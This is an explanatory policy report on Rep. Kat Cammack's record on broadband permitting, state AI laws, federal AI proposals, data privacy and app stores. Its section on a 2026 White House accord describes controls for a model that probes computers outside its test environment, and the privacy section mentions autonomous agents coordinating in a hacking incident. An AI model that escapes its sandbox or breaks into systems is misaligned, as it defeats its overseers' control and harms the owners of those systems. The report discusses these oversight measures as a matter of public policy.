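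The main federal program for rural coverage is Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), which has $42.45 billion in grants. States receive the money and choose companies to serve homes and businesses that lack adequate service. Florida's share is about $1.2 billion. Cammack named internet access as one of her reasons for joining the committee, but in 2021 she voted against the infrastructure law that created BEAD. All but 13 House Republicans also voted against it, and the law covered far more than broadband, so her vote does not show that she opposed the grants. She does not appear to have set out a detailed position on how states should spend them, or on spectrum for connected farming.

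Each party blames the other for BEAD's slow start. Matsui accused the Trump administration of freezing the program and threatening to undo the states' work with new rules. Hudson blamed four years of delay under Biden, and said the money would get stuck in reviews unless Congress changed the permitting process, according to the committee's *C&T Subcommittee Forwards Broadband Permitting Bills to Full Committee*. Both have a point, because the program, which Congress created in 2021, had connected no homes when Biden left office, and the new administration then changed the rules in June 2025 and made states take new bids. In April 2026 the program was still months from implementation, according to *Better Broadband Needs Better Permitting Rules* (Loesel, 2026).

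Loesel gave the example of a company in rural Utah that waited nearly three years for a permit to repair a cable on federal land. The federal government owns nearly two-thirds of Utah but only about an eighth of Florida, so delays like this should be less common in Cammack's state.

On December 3, 2025, the full committee approved seven broadband permitting bills, six of them bipartisan (Neenan, 2025, *House Commerce Committee Clears Broadband Permitting Bills*). The seventh, H.R. 2289, would set deadlines for state and local decisions and limit environmental reviews. Democrats said it would weaken environmental protection and lead to automatic approvals when short-staffed local governments missed the deadlines, according to *House Energy and Commerce Committee Advances Broadband Permitting Package*, published by RCRC, a group of rural California counties. The bill passed 26–24 on party lines.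 Four of the committee's Republicans did not vote, so the tally does not show whether Cammack voted.

Supporters of permitting reform also cited the race with China to build AI, as in the industry letter described in Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband Coalition Pushes for Passage of Permitting Reform Bill*. That argument is strongest for long-distance fiber. The case for rural homes depends on BEAD, and a consultant quoted in Fierce Network's *House moves on broadband permit reform* thought the bills might have little effect on BEAD. A Senate committee had approved a separate broadband permitting bill by July 22, 2026, according to John Thune's office (2026).

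## State AI laws, data privacy and frontier models, 2025 and 2026

House Republicans wanted to limit state and local power over AI as well as broadband permits. In May 2025 they proposed a moratorium barring states, counties and cities from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Cammack voted for the bill containing the moratorium, both in committee and on the House floor. She does not appear to have said publicly what she thought of the moratorium.

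### The state AI law moratorium

The Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the moratorium into its part of the Republican budget package. The moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include older software that produces a score or recommendation. States could have kept passing AI laws but could not have enforced them until 2035.

The version that reached the House floor had exceptions for:

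- laws that mainly remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits and procurement;
- general laws that treat AI like any other technology;
- reasonable fees, based on cost, that apply equally to other systems;
- provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

Under the moratorium, a state could still have sued an employer that used AI to screen job applications under an ordinary ban on racial discrimination, because the ban applies to human recruiters too. It could not have enforced a law requiring yearly bias tests of AI hiring tools. The moratorium would have blocked most of Colorado's 2024 law on AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions. Florida's 2024 law requiring disclaimers on AI-generated political ads would probably have survived at least in part, because breaking it is a misdemeanor.

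The committee approved its part of the package on May 14, 2025, by 30 votes to 24. All its Republicans, including Cammack, voted in favor. The House passed the whole package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, and Cammack again voted for it.

These votes are weak evidence of her view of the moratorium. The package ran to more than 1,000 pages and included tax cuts, changes to Medicaid and money for border security. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who also voted for it, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Cammack had more reason to know about it, since it came from her own committee, but she could have disliked it and still voted for the package because she wanted the tax cuts.

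In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium to fit the rules for budget bills. States would have had to pause their AI laws only if they took a share of a new $500 million federal fund. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and musicians, but she withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Florida's two senators, both Republicans, voted with the majority.

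Two days later Cammack voted for the final package, which no longer included the moratorium. She had also supported the earlier version that included it.

### The arguments over state laws

The day before the House vote in May, Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for the moratorium before Cammack's Commerce subcommittee. In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, he said that too much regulation would deny Americans the benefits of AI and help China catch up. He wanted Congress to impose a "learning period moratorium" on excessive rules. His model was the internet, which he said was largely "born free" thanks to bipartisan policies of the 1990s.

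Uniform rules have an advantage for AI because a developer usually offers the same model in every state, and training a separate version for each would be very expensive. If California requires a change to how a company trains a model, people in Florida get the changed model too, although they have no vote in California. A single rule would also spare startups the cost of checking many state laws, which fits the concern for small companies that Cammack expressed in 2024.

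The internet precedent is weaker than it looks, however. The moratorium Congress imposed on the states in 1998 blocked only certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and it initially lasted three years. The 2025 proposal was far broader, would have lasted ten years, and included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended. A ten-year freeze that began in 2015 would have started before the first modern chatbots and ended after hundreds of millions of people were using them.

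Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, opposed the moratorium. States had already acted on deepfakes and on AI in hiring while Congress was still debating. A bad state law also does less damage than a bad national one, because other states can avoid copying it. The case for state laws is strongest for local uses of AI, such as insurance, schools and policing, which states already regulate. It is weaker for the design of frontier models, where one large state's rule can in effect apply nationwide.

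Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, sided with the states against much of his own party. He called the loss of state power over AI a subsidy to big technology companies, and said states needed that power to protect children and local electricity and water supplies. In December 2025 he proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida, with parental controls on chatbots and a requirement to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

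A week later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. DeSantis replied that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation. He was right, because displacing state law generally takes an act of Congress, but a governor might still give up a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant. The broadband money came from BEAD, which funds rural internet connections, so the policy could have cost districts like Cammack's money. She does not appear to have sided with either man.

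### Federal proposals in 2026

In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to protect intellectual property and free speech, avoid new regulatory bodies, and preempt state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI policy documents. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, control over zoning, and rules for their own use of AI, but they could not regulate how companies develop models.

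This proposal is more defensible than the 2025 moratorium because Congress would write a national policy while preempting state laws. But if Congress barred states from regulating frontier models and required little of developers itself, the result would be close to the moratorium, with no end date. Cammack warned against overregulation in 2024, so she would probably like that the framework rules out creating a new agency, but she does not appear to have commented on it.

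In June, Trump ordered officials to develop a way for the government to review frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a voluntary arrangement at the White House on August 4, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The administration did not plan to publish the arrangement. Secrecy can be justified for some test questions, since publishing a list of dangerous biology problems would help people who want to misuse it. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on which models need a review, and it puts small companies that were not at the meeting at a disadvantage.

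Meanwhile, some House members from both parties wanted to impose legal duties on frontier developers. On July 23, 2026, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for audits and transparency reports from these developers. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. A stand-alone bill lets Congress deal with frontier models without first settling every other dispute about AI.

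The bill had not become law by late September, when the leading companies voluntarily promised outside audits. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cammack does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill, but in September she endorsed the general idea of federal limits on frontier models.

### The September accord and her interview

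On September 29, 2026, Cammack told Fox Business that she wanted a national data standard first and then guardrails to "rein in frontier models". She also praised a self-regulation agreement that technology executives had made with Trump that day.

The agreement was the White House accord on superintelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting.

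CCTV News' *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) described the four layers of control that the companies agreed to. A model under test might start probing a computer outside its test environment.

1. The company's monitoring system should detect the attempt and block it.
2. An internal team should find out why it happened and correct the problem.
3. An independent outside auditor should assess whether the company's controls work.
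4. A committee of the company's board should read the auditors' reports and make sure that managers fix what the auditors found.

The companies also agreed to watch for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to develop common standards.

These are sensible steps, and a company that took them seriously would be safer. But the accord has no penalties for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. He also said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole enterprise.

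A public company chooses and pays its own financial auditor, but the law requires the audit, a federal board inspects the larger auditing firms, and an executive who deliberately misleads an auditor can be punished. Under the accord, by contrast, an AI company that hid a failed test from its auditor would only be breaking a promise, unless some other law applied. The four steps also do not include a public report, whereas the FRONTIER Act would provide for transparency reports.

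Rugaber and colleagues reported that experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should trust self-policing so much, and pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

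The day before the meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. This was the best evidence for self-regulation that week, because it showed that a company can stop voluntarily, even to its own disadvantage. A company is less likely to stop when a rival is about to release a similar model, and the accord does little to change that incentive.

Trump said the same day that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails", but Cammack wanted guardrails eventually. Her position is compatible with the accord, which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". She does not appear to have specified which models her guardrails would cover, what they would require or who would enforce them.

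### Whether a data standard should come first

A national data standard would be a single federal law on how companies collect, use and share personal information. About 20 states have broad privacy laws. Congress has tried to write a national one for years. In 2022, before Cammack joined the Energy and Commerce Committee, it approved a bill 53–2, but the full House never voted on it. In 2024 the committee's leaders canceled a meeting to consider a successor bill.

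One recurring dispute is whether a federal law should preempt state laws. California's representatives don't want it to replace a stronger state law, while businesses see little point in a national standard that leaves 20 state standards in place. The other recurring dispute is whether people may sue companies themselves or must rely on government officials to enforce the law. Cammack does not appear to have published a detailed proposal on either issue.

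There are good reasons to want such a law, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, often with little idea what a company may do with the conversation. It would have much less effect on other AI risks, as the following table shows for a typical privacy law.

| Risk | Likely effect of a privacy law |
|---|---|
| A company sells or reuses intimate chatbot conversations | Large. The law could require consent or ban the practice |
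| A model reveals private details from its training data | Moderate. The law could limit collection, but removing data from a trained model is difficult |
| A criminal uses AI and purchased personal data to write convincing scams | Moderate. Less data would be for sale, but criminals already have a great deal from past breaches |
| An AI hiring tool discriminates | Small, unless the law also has a civil rights section, as the 2022 bill did |
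| A deepfake shows a candidate taking a bribe | Small. Privacy laws usually exempt public information, and the forger is breaking other rules anyway |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Almost none. The relevant knowledge is in scientific papers |
| An AI agent breaks into other computers | Almost none. The agent needs skill at hacking, which does not depend on personal data |

The last two are the risks people usually mean when they talk about reining in frontier models, and the September accord covers both. The hacking risk was no longer hypothetical. By August 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI had described how its autonomous agents coordinated during an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limits on the sale of location data would not have prevented that incident.

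Cammack's sequence, data privacy first and frontier models second, could still make sense as legislative strategy. Privacy is popular, the committee has worked on it for years, and members who agreed on a data law might find it easier to agree on frontier models next. A data law would also settle some questions AI developers face now, such as whether they may train on customers' messages.

But requiring a data privacy law before a frontier-model law is hard to defend on the merits, because the second doesn't depend on the first. An auditor can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack without knowing how long a shop may keep its customers' addresses. Congress could pass the two laws in either order or together. Putting privacy first would delay rules for frontier models until Congress passes a bill it has repeatedly failed to pass, while the models improve every few months.

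The data standard could also affect state AI laws directly. Some state privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling, and California has used its privacy law to regulate automated decisions about jobs and loans. A national standard that preempted state privacy laws could remove these protections.

### Her claim about China's "digital twins"

Two months before the interview, in mid-July 2026, Cammack told the Nation Summit, an event run by the Washington news outlet The Hill, that "the Chinese government has already deployed digital twins of every member of Congress" and was using data it had harvested. The Hill reported the remarks, and C0RI0LANUS (2026), a user of the link-sharing site Drudge Retort, reposted the quotation in *GOP Rep*.

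A digital twin in this sense is a computer model of how a particular person talks and behaves. Unlike a deepfake, which is meant to fool an audience, a twin can be useful to an analyst in private. Suppose a foreign official wanted to know how Cammack would react to a tariff on Chinese tractors. The official's staff could collect her votes, speeches and posts on trade and farming and give them to a language model along with the proposal. The model could then draft a statement in her style and predict her vote.

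Cammack offered no evidence that China had done this, according to Garely, in *Has China cloned your congressman?*. No government agency appears to have publicly confirmed it either. She may have heard something in a private briefing, but listeners cannot check that.

Garely cited a 2025 paper by researchers from Johns Hopkins University and two AI companies. They built models from an archive of every tweet members of Congress sent during their terms. The models wrote tweets "largely indistinguishable" from the members' own. The researchers also used the models to predict votes and estimate which members might break with their party.

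Garely concluded that China could easily build such models, and that somebody almost certainly will. He thought a government could use them to rehearse negotiations or work out which threats would be most effective against a politician. This seems possible, but how much such a model would add is less clear. Most members vote with their party most of the time, so anyone can predict most votes without AI. The valuable predictions are of votes against the party, and public statements reveal less about those because politicians and their staff choose what to publish. Private messages or medical records would be far more useful to a blackmailer.

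A data standard would help protect only the private data. It could reduce the personal information that companies hold and foreign spies can steal, and a 2024 law already restricts data brokers from selling sensitive information to Chinese-controlled companies. But it could not stop Beijing from reading congressional speeches. Green (2026), in *Cammack says there is 'absolutely' foreign interference on Capitol Hill*, reported that Cammack was also seeking that month to change House rules to require background checks for staff. Checks might catch a staff member working for a foreign government, but a foreign government could build a digital twin without one.

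### The App Store Freedom Act

Cammack's most detailed proposal for regulating technology companies is the App Store Freedom Act, H.R. 3209, which she introduced in May 2025. It would apply to companies that run an app store with more than 100 million US users and also control the phone's operating system, which in practice means Apple and Google.

Under the bill, these companies would have to let people install apps from other stores, choose outside apps as their defaults, and remove or hide apps that came with the phone. They could not force developers to use their payment systems. They would also have to give outside developers access to the same phone features their own apps use. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

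Her argument is about competition. Apple and Google have long charged many developers up to 30 percent of digital sales, and developers who object have few other ways to reach phone users. Apple says its control protects customers from malware and fraud, and people who install apps from unknown websites do take a greater risk. Still, Apple has always let Mac owners install software from elsewhere, with warnings and security checks, and phones could work similarly.

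The bill could affect AI, though it is not an AI bill. An AI assistant needs access to other parts of a phone to book a table or answer a message, and Apple and Google can give their own assistants better access than competitors get. Equal access would help companies such as OpenAI, as well as smaller ones. It would also let more outside software access people's messages and calendars, which would make the privacy rules Cammack wants more important.

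The bill can be reconciled with the REINS Act because Congress itself would write the central duties into the law. The 100-million-user threshold also exempts small companies. Congress could regulate frontier models similarly, by writing audit requirements into a statute that applies only to the largest developers, but Cammack has not introduced such a bill.
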